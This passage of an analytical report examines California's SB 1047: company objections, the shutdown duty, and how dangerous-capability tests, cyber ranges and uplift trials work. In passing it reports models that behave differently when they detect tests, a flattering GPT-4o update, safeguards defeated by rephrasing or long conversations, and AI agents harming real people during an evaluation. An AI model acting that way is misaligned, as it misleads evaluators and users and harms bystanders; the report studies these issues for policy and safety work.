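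A Seoul signatory also faced no legal penalty for breaking its word, so it could promise something before knowing how to do it. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI's commitments showed how little the bill required, but they also accused OpenAI of not keeping its assurances. They said it had released GPT-4 in India too early, against its own safety procedures, and had claimed strict security controls despite a major breach. If they are right, a promise from OpenAI is poor evidence that it does what it promised. A company may break a promise because it is unwilling, rather than unable, to keep it, and that was why they wanted a law.

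The commitments are therefore good evidence that large developers could test their models and publish a plan, but much weaker evidence that a developer could know in advance whether its tests and safeguards would satisfy a court.

### Anthropic's objections in July

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been following a plan of this kind for less than a year. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and adopts stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies with the resources to train a covered model. But it would not support the bill unless legislators amended it.

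Anthropic's main objection came from the same experience. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, and applying it for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that AI safety had no settled best practices for a state to enforce, and that officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Under the July text, the state could have sued over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. The Frontier Model Division, a new agency with no experience of building frontier models, would have helped define what was adequate.

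Anthropic proposed to penalise harm and leave the precautions to the companies. Each developer of a covered model would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose poor plan had materially contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if a terrorist had used the model to cause it.

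Critics such as Howard had argued that toolmakers should not be held responsible for what other people do with their tools. Anthropic accepted this for laptops, because a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a customer from planning an attack. It thought AI developers differed because they can, in principle, train a model to refuse to help. This argument is persuasive for a model on the developer's own servers, but less so once somebody has downloaded the weights and can train the model to stop refusing.

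The proposal's main merit is flexibility, because a developer knows its models better than an agency does and could change its methods as it learned. But the threat of liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer is worth. Compensation also cannot help people who have already died. Anthropic expected the approach to appeal to honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but the public would also be exposed to those risks without having chosen them.

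The proposal also would not have removed the uncertainty that investors complained about. It would have delayed a court's review until after a disaster, but the court would still have had to compare the company's plan with best practices that, by Anthropic's own account, did not yet exist.

### Which proposals legislators adopted

Wiener acknowledged that the August amendments did not include everything Anthropic had requested, but believed he had addressed its "core concerns", according to Pluribus News. On the main points he had:

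| Anthropic's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing state agency took over some of its work and gained the power to make binding rules for auditors |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Mostly adopted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
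| Remove the reference to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Adopted |
| Stop expecting developers to specify every test before training | Adopted: developers had to record specific tests before release |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million, without the percentage |
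| Remove the customer checks by cloud companies | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days, up from 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Not adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protections to false statements and breaches of the safety plan | Not adopted, though legislators eased the rules for contractors |
| Remove the catch-all clause from the definition of critical harm | Not adopted |

Anthropic had also wanted developers to publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years. A late version of *SB 1047* required them to keep the unredacted plan for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

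Some people thought the legislature had conceded too much. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's* describes industry experts who felt the changes undermined the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests.

### Anthropic's verdict in August

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. He set out the arguments on both sides and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

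The first benefit he described was honesty. Some developers still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. The bill would have made every covered developer adopt a plan and tell the truth about it, which Anthropic thought had very little downside. Anthropic also approved of linking liability to the quality of a company's plan, because this gave developers a reason to write plans that worked. The immature science was a reason to avoid detailed rules, but Anthropic thought it was also a reason to push companies to invest in better science.

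Like OpenAI, Anthropic thought federal rules might be best in theory. But it expected that people might be able to seriously misuse AI systems in as little as one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act by then.

Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use their powers. Auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care, and the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought these burdens would "likely" be manageable if the state was judicious, so its favourable verdict depended partly on how officials behaved. It suggested that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, once the industry had established best practices.

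Anthropic's opinion deserves weight because it would have had to comply with the bill and had declined to support it a month earlier. But it stood to gain, since the bill would have made its competitors adopt plans like the one it already had. Its judgment that the burden was "feasible" was also about "companies like ours". Anthropic kept its models' weights on its own servers, so it did not face the difficulty that Meta and other open-weight developers would have had with copies beyond their control.

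## Whether a developer could shut its models down

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown". Whether it could comply depended on which copies of the model it had to be able to stop, and legislators changed that at least three times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, and the important ones for this duty are those of 8 April, 5 June, 20 June and 22 August.

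The changes affected some companies much more than others, as three hypothetical developers illustrate. A self-hosting developer runs its model only on its own servers and sells access over the internet. A cloud-hosted developer also sells access from its own servers, but lets a cloud provider run copies for the provider's customers. An open-weight developer has published its model's weights for anyone to download.

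### From every computer to the developer's own copies

The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" was any individual, company or other non-governmental group, so the definition covered almost every machine outside government. It expressly included machines "remotely provided by agreement", such as rented servers.

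The self-hosting developer could have met this duty, because no copy had left its servers. The cloud-hosted developer would have needed its provider's cooperation, which it could have secured by contract. The open-weight developer would have had to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, unless it could first show that the model was safe enough to be exempt from the duty. Building in an off switch would not have solved the problem, because anyone who downloads published weights can run them with software that lacks the switch.

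The AI Alliance and CalChamber were therefore right about the spring text. CalChamber complained in early April that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control".

The California Legislature's draft of 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or "a person that operates a computing cluster". The change excluded private laptops but still covered large data centres, whoever owned them. Read literally, the draft still required the developer of an open-weight model to be able to stop a copy that a stranger was running in a data centre the developer had no dealings with.

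An exception in the same draft probably spared it. A full shutdown did not include stopping a model used under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open-source licence fits this description, since anyone who accepts the terms may use the software. But the exception never mentioned published weights, and its limits were unclear. A developer that approved each download request individually was using discretion and might have lost the exception. A chatbot company that offered everyone the same terms might have argued that it qualified, and so escaped a duty it could easily have performed.

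The Assembly privacy committee's June analysis of *SB 1047* quotes CalChamber calling the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". The first complaint was fair, but the second was weaker because the exception removed most of the problem for a model released under a standard open licence.

The committee rewrote the definition in the draft of 20 June, dropping the references to computers and licences. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, instead of into the model itself. It told open-source developers they could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

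The committee's wording did not fully match its explanation. The wording limited derivatives to those the developer controlled, but put no such limit on "a covered model". Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz pointed out this gap in August.

A reasonable answer to him was that the same draft counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, and the developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. On that reading, "a covered model" referred only to the developer's own original. But copies of a computer file are identical, and the draft did not explain how to tell a model from a copy of it. A court would probably have followed the committee's stated purpose, but a cautious company could not have been sure of that.

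Legislators had closed the gap by the 22 August draft. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares that draft with the bill as passed and shows the same definition in both. The definition covers the training of a covered model, "a covered model controlled by a developer" and all derivatives controlled by a developer. It requires the developer to be able to stop "all" of these, where the June text had "any".

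| Draft | What the self-hosting developer had to be able to stop | What the cloud-hosted developer had to be able to stop | What the open-weight developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | The model on its own servers | Its own copies and the provider's | Every copy on any private computer, which was impossible |
| 5 June | The model on its own servers | Its own copies and the provider's | Its own copies and, unless the licence exception applied, any copy in a large data centre |
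| 20 June | Training, and the model on its own servers | Training, and the copies it controlled | Training, and the copies it controlled; on Ramaswamy's reading, the published model too |
| 22 August, and as passed | Training, and the model on its own servers | Training, and the copies it controlled | Training, and the copies it controlled |

A few words were enough to fix SB 1047's shutdown duty, although Kevin McKinley of Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in August that the bill was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

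### What "controlled" meant

The final text of SB 1047 did not define "controlled", but this hardly mattered for a developer that hosted its own model. Such a developer could block requests, stop the programs running the model or switch off the machines. It could also interrupt training without losing all its work, since developers save the weights at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy.

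Administrators at a company with its own servers can already turn them off, which also weakens Ramaswamy's warning that hackers would exploit the required switch. An attacker might misuse the administrators' access with or without the bill, and the bill did not require the company to create a new way in.

Control was harder to determine when a developer's model ran in the cloud. If the developer rented machines and ran the model itself, it clearly controlled the copies. If the provider ran the model and sold access to its own customers, both companies had some control, and whether the developer's shutdown duty covered those copies would have depended on their contract. A developer with a contractual right to make the provider stop would presumably have had control, but one that had signed away this right could have argued that it had none and that the duty did not apply. The spring drafts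 had been clearer because they named machines provided by agreement.

Under the control test, a developer that published its model's weights had to be able to shut down only its own copies, while one that kept them private had to be able to shut down every copy. The shutdown duty was therefore weakest for open releases, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. The limit was sensible because no developer could shut down copies it didn't control, but it meant that protection against dangerous open models had to come from the bill's ban on release at unreasonable risk and its duty of reasonable care over modified copies.

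### The objection after June

Some critics kept making the objection after the committee's amendments. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent on 11 August, Wiener told Representative Lofgren that she had described the shutdown provision inaccurately. He wrote that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the model was in its possession, and that "the bill is clear" that this responsibility ended once the developer had open-sourced it.

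Wiener was right about the provision's purpose but overstated its clarity, because the limit on covered models themselves appeared only in the amendments later that month. Other readers had taken the June wording at face value. A legal note by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, summarised the "kill switch" as applying to training, to a covered model, or to derivatives controlled by a developer, and stated no limit for covered models.

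By late August the objection no longer applied. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that open-source developers might be unable to comply. If it was referring to the shutdown duty, its criticism was out of date. CalChamber's veto request in September focused on liability for what other people did with a model, which was a stronger objection.

Supporters also cited outdated text. An undated Substack post on *SB 1047* conceded that the original shutdown language was incompatible with open models, then defended what it called the current version by quoting the phrase "custody, control, or possession". Legislators had removed that phrase in June, and in August they added the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, which the post also discusses. Its conclusion was still correct, because the final text would not have required Meta to be able to shut down copies of Llama that other people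 ran.

### The separate duty on data centres

The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that operated computing clusters. Besides the minimum capacity, the definition of a cluster required networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft noted. The final text kept this definition.

Until June, drafts of the bill required an operator to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", a phrase they did not explain and the committee deleted. As passed, the bill required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using "to train or operate models under the customer's control". It did not require the operator to judge whether a particular model was dangerous, or specify when the operator should shut resources down. A company that rents out machines already needs to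 be able to cut off customers' access, for example when they stop paying.

It was hard to tell which customers the duty covered. It applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, but the bill gave no period over which to measure this. A customer renting one percent of the smallest qualifying cluster, or 10^18 operations a second, would take about three years at full speed to reach the 10^26 threshold. The bill left unclear whether such a customer was using "sufficient" resources from the first day, after three years or not at all. An operator could have avoided the problem by keeping a shutdown capability for all customers, but would still have had to decide whose identity and purposes to check.

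An operator would have faced far smaller penalties for a breach than a developer could have. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Unlike the main penalties for developers, these did not depend on harm or an imminent threat.

In principle, this duty on data centre owners could have stopped some copies that an open-weight developer could not. If a criminal group had downloaded a model and run it on thousands of rented processors, the data centre's owner could have turned the processors off. But running a finished model takes far fewer machines than training one, so most people using downloaded copies would never have rented enough computing power to trigger the duty. Someone who owned suitable hardware would not have needed to rent any.

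### Shutting down a model that others depend on

According to AGORA's copy, the final text also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. The committee's June text did not include this duty.

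Suppose a water company uses a hosted model to help schedule its pumps, and the developer discovers that criminals are using the same model to attack banks. Shutting the model down would end its part in the attacks but might also interrupt the water supply. The final text of SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to act promptly, but not to shut everything down at once, so the developer could have stopped the criminals' access first and given the water company time to change systems.

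The clause required a developer to consider disruption but gave no guidance on how much disruption would justify a delay. A developer might also not know who depended on its model, especially when a cloud provider dealt with the customers. A sensible plan would have identified those customers before an emergency.

Fei-Fei Li worried about developers switching off models that others had built on. This was a real concern for people who rented access to a hosted model, but they already ran that risk without SB 1047, since a company can withdraw its own service for commercial reasons. The bill would have added another possible reason for withdrawal, along with a modest duty to consider the consequences.

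### Stolen copies and late warnings

A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model that it cannot reach, however broadly the shutdown duty is written. Meta could not have recalled the downloaded copies of Llama 3 if it had later discovered a serious danger. A stolen copy could also have kept running after the developer turned off all its own servers. Under SB 1047's final text, that copy would have been a covered model derivative, but not one that the developer controlled.

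For stolen weights, the useful duty was the duty to protect them from theft in the first place. A court order would have added little, because a court can enforce an order only against people it can identify and reach. This was true even though the committee's June analysis listed a full shutdown and the deletion of a model's weights among the orders a court could make, and the final text allowed injunctions and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

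Even for a hosted model, the ability to shut it down is useful only if the developer realises in time that it should. SB 1047 left most of that problem to the developer. The safety and security protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, but the bill did not set those conditions. The developer had to follow its protocol, so it could not ignore a promise to stop its model after a certain event. If it had chosen vague conditions, or had no good way of detecting the event, it might still have failed to shut the model down.

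The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents had a similar weakness. It ran from when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, so a company that monitored its systems closely would have had to report sooner than one that did not. The duty of reasonable care gave companies some reason to monitor, because a court could have treated poor monitoring as careless, but the bill did not specify how much monitoring was enough.

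How much a late shutdown would achieve depends on the harm. If a hosted model is carrying out a cyberattack, turning it off ends its part in the attack, although any malicious software it has already installed may keep working. The same goes for a model that is acting on its own with little human oversight. If the model has already given someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, turning it off does not take them back. To prevent that harm, the developer needs to find the capability before release or block the request.

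In April 2025, OpenAI discovered a much milder problem only after release. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and on the 28th it began to withdraw the update. By the company's account, restoring the earlier version took about a day. Most of its tests before release had looked good, and it went ahead even though some testers felt that something was slightly off. The flattery was not a critical harm, and one case cannot show how quickly a company would act in an emergency. But OpenAI had no technical difficulty withdrawing a model it hosted. It took longer to find out that it needed to, even though ordinary users could see the fault in their conversations. A dangerous capability that only a few malicious people knew how to use could take much longer to notice.

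## Whether testing before release could show a model was safe enough

SB 1047 relied heavily on developers to find dangerous capabilities before release. Its early drafts also called for a judgement about those capabilities before training, which gave critics one of their strongest objections.

### The catch-22 and the limited duty exemption

CalChamber and its allies argued that the March draft created a "catch-22" by requiring a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability. They said a developer needed this finding to start training a model, but could not make the finding without a trained model to test.

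The coalition was right about testing but wrong that this requirement blocked training. In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it could not, it could still train the model after setting up cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It then had to test the finished model, and could make the determination then. The committee thought most developers probably could not make it earlier.

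Another clause in the March draft was harder to defend. It would have barred developers from starting to train a model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Developers would have had to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist, and the clause could have stopped a training run. The final text does not include this ban.

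Legislators later renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption". Under the bill's 5 June draft, a developer could choose to claim it before training if the new model would be no more capable than an existing one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had the exemption. This was little use to a company trying to build the world's most capable model. A developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other requirements.

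The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless removed the exemption in June, partly because it accepted CalChamber's complaint. The committee also reasoned that, since the bill treated models above the computing threshold as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them from nearly all its requirements. The amendment ended the catch-22, but it also required a safety protocol and a risk assessment for every covered model, even if the developer was sure the model was harmless.

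Developers often let outside experts test a model before release. In July, Anthropic also pointed out that the bill could be read as forbidding this until somebody had already tested the model. The final text solved the problem by letting developers use an unassessed model for training and "reasonable evaluation". A developer still had to write a testing procedure before training, but could revise it later.

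### From excluding a danger to looking for it carefully

Over the same months, legislators changed what the tests had to achieve.

| Text in 2024 | Standard | What the developer's tests had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Show that the model did not have the capability or come close to it, even after later modification |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | Show the same thing, but without "full certainty or practical certainty" |
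| 20 June | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Show that the model and its derivatives did not pose such a risk |
| August, and as passed | "Reasonable care" to evaluate whether there is an unreasonable risk | Look for the risk as a careful developer would, taking safeguards into account where appropriate |

Under the March standard, tests had to support the conclusion that a model lacked certain capabilities. The committee's June amendments based the standard on risk instead, which depends partly on safeguards. A model that can answer advanced questions about viruses may pose little risk if it reliably refuses to help with weapons. The August amendments then replaced the duty to reach a conclusion with a duty to inquire carefully.

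Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and finds nothing alarming, but a researcher later finds a way to phrase questions so that the model gives instructions for a weapon. Under the March text, the developer would have had to defend its conclusion that the model lacked this capability. The final testing duty would instead have required it to defend its methods, for example by showing that a careful developer would not have thought to try that phrasing.

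The final text separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This ban referred to the risk itself, not to how carefully the developer had measured it. Under a literal reading, a developer could test carefully, miss a dangerous capability and still break the ban. A court might have avoided that result by considering only what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not require it to.

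### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Nobody can test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe by attempting one. Evaluators use safer tasks that need some of the same skills, and then argue from the results to the real danger. They usually work through these steps:

1. They decide what kind of attacker to worry about. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, assumes a person with general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field, who can question the model repeatedly but has no laboratory.
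2. They choose the tasks. These may be written questions, isolated hacking puzzles, attacks on a simulated network, or practical work that volunteers attempt with and without a model's help.
3. They choose which version of the model to test. The version with its refusals and filters shows what an ordinary user could get from it. A version without them shows what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards.
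4. They try to draw out the model's best performance by giving it good instructions, software tools and enough computing power. Researchers call this elicitation.
5. They compare the results with a threshold and decide whether to test further, add safeguards or hold the model back.

If a model completes a dangerous task even once, evaluators know it can do so under those conditions, but a failure shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and computing budget it was given. A model that fails without tools often succeeds with them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test set-up unless the researchers explain how they elicited the behaviour.

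Safeguards are also difficult to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that people keep inventing ways around refusals, so testing a model with its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 that similarly warned that a model may refuse a dangerous request when a tester makes it outright, but comply when a user works towards it over a long conversation.

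Models also sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use and respond differently. A reassuring result may therefore reflect the test conditions more than the model's normal behaviour.

Even a clear demonstration of a capability does not measure the chance of a disaster. *FUSE* notes that harm also depends on who is using the model, what they intend and which filters are in place. SB 1047's final text required a developer to assess both whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm and whether the risk was unreasonable. A capability test can help answer the first question, but the second also requires a judgement about attackers and safeguards.

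### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model attempts a simulated cyberattack 10 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence, a statistician sets that chance equal to 5 percent:

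(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failures in a row, the upper limit on a model's success rate is about 26 percent, because a model with that rate would still fail all 10 runs about one time in 20. With 100 failures the limit falls to about 3 percent, and with 300 to about 1 percent. For large numbers of runs, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

Even a 1 percent success rate may matter if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This is less worrying when attacks need scarce materials or when the first attempt alerts the victim.

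Repeating a test reduces statistical uncertainty only about the set-up the evaluators used. If a model fails thousands of times without the right tools, evaluators still learn little about what it would do with those tools. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, although a real attacker can learn from failures and change tactics.

### Cyber tests that models soon solved

The best public record of such tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Its test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

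AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, gives results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because one success shows that an attack is possible under the test conditions. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can be notably more capable without a new release. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it may therefore have to test again.

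AISI also uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. To keep results comparable between models, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens of text, compared with 100 million in its network simulations. Mythos Preview still completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software work, said the same month that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

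When a model solves every task in a test, its developer gets a clear warning, so the test still has some use for a law like SB 1047. But evaluators can no longer tell from the test how far the model's abilities extend, or how much more dangerous the next model is.

AISI therefore built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. The models had to recover a form of the administrator's password from the research part of a fictional company's network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time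 AISI used it.

These results could overstate the danger, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could also understate it, because the models might have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human helper. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the findings as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

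The cost of running such a test would not have been a serious obstacle to compliance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, compared with the $100 million in computing power that would have made a model subject to SB 1047. It is much harder to design a realistic test and keep it difficult enough as models improve.

### Trials with human volunteers

Simulated networks suit tests of cyberattacks because real attacks also happen on computers. Biological weapons require laboratory work, and a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading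 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no language models.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four people with AI access (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

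The trial leaves open whether the models made a difference, because so few people finished in either group that only a very large effect would have been clear. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success from AI access only about 36 percent of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. One was growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

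They also warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The volunteers were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with AI access never showed a model a photograph of their work. A trained biologist might have got far more help from the same models. An average effect is also an incomplete guide to the risk of catastrophe, because a single successful attacker could be enough to cause one.

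RAND, an American research organisation, ran a similar trial for AISI, this time on hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, it gave half of 157 participants access to AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated gains for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The models' safeguards were on, and half of the participants with AI access had requests refused.

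RAND published these results in May 2026, the month AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved both of its network simulations without human help. The findings are compatible because RAND had tested people using 2025 models. But a developer that cited RAND's trial in May as evidence about a new model would have been relying on outdated results. The biology trial had the same problem, because two new models came out while it was running and the researchers published their findings six months after it ended. A company could not realistically repeat such a trial for every release, though it could use one to check whether its quicker tests predict what people can actually do.

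### Who runs the tests and what they report

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. Bowen and colleagues reviewed these documents and similar disclosures in early 2025 and found large differences. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model compared results with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models that rarely refused requests and reported whether they had crossed set thresholds, but gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Meta disclosed only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1.

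Most of these models date from the year of the SB 1047 debate, so they show what the bill might have changed. Its final text required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, but did not require them to publish those records. Bowen and colleagues note that the bill also did not explicitly require tests both with and without safeguards.

Some developers have a rule for what to do when early tests are inconclusive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that promises in-depth tests if its first tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The reviewers gave the company only half marks for elicitation because it did not show that its methods matched what real attackers would try. But the rule is workable, since a company can follow it without proving that a model is safe. It could also add its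 strongest safeguards whenever doubt remains, though that approach suits a model on the developer's own servers better than one with published weights.

Outside testers can check a developer's work only if they have access to the model. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI had no legal power to demand access and relied on companies' goodwill. Two months earlier, Kelly had described reports that both companies might stop submitting new models in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. SB 1047 would not have solved this problem, because it did not require anyone outside the company to test the model before release. Its auditors could have seen a developer's unredacted records, but their job was to check compliance.

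Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation for which it had given them internet access. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work about a month later, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. SB 1047's assessment before release would have come too late for some of these risks. The bill's cybersecurity and shutdown duties would have applied from the start of training, but it exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the assessment without saying what made an evaluation reasonable.

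### Whether the final text required more than tests could provide

Developers could have run the tests SB 1047 required, although the immature science of testing would have made the results less informative. The bill's final text did not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. Several companies were already testing their own models in 2024, and AISI examined more than 30 leading AI systems in about two years.

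Testing alone could not have shown that a very capable model would never enable a critical harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether tests for biological and chemical risks underestimate or overestimate them.

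That limit is a strong objection to the March text and still a serious one to the "reasonable assurance" standard of June, but a much weaker one to the bill as passed. In AGORA's copy of the final text, developers had to assess in their annual statement of compliance the risk that following the safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. Legislators would have had no reason to require this if they had expected developers to eliminate the risk.

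The ban on release at unreasonable risk would still have left developers with difficult decisions, especially when tests were ambiguous. A company whose model broke into Zero Energy on every run would have known that it needed strong safeguards against hacking. But if a company had results like those of the biology trial, its best estimate would have been that the model gave novices a modest benefit, and it could not have ruled out that the model more than doubled their chance of success on a typical task. The bill did not say whether that possibility would make release unreasonable.

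## Whether a developer could answer for modified copies of its model

SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled, but several of its other duties also applied to copies outside the developer's control. For example, a company might publish the weights of a covered model after careful testing, and a stranger might then fine-tune a copy until it helped with attacks that the original refused to discuss. Responsibility for that copy depended on the draft of the bill, and mostly on how much computing power the stranger had used.

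### How the cut-off moved

The bill as introduced in February 2024, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), treated any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative, however much it had been changed. The main duties fell on the developer of the original. If a second company had retrained the model with more computing power than the original had used, the result would still have been a derivative. The first developer would then have had to answer for a model that was mostly the second company's work.

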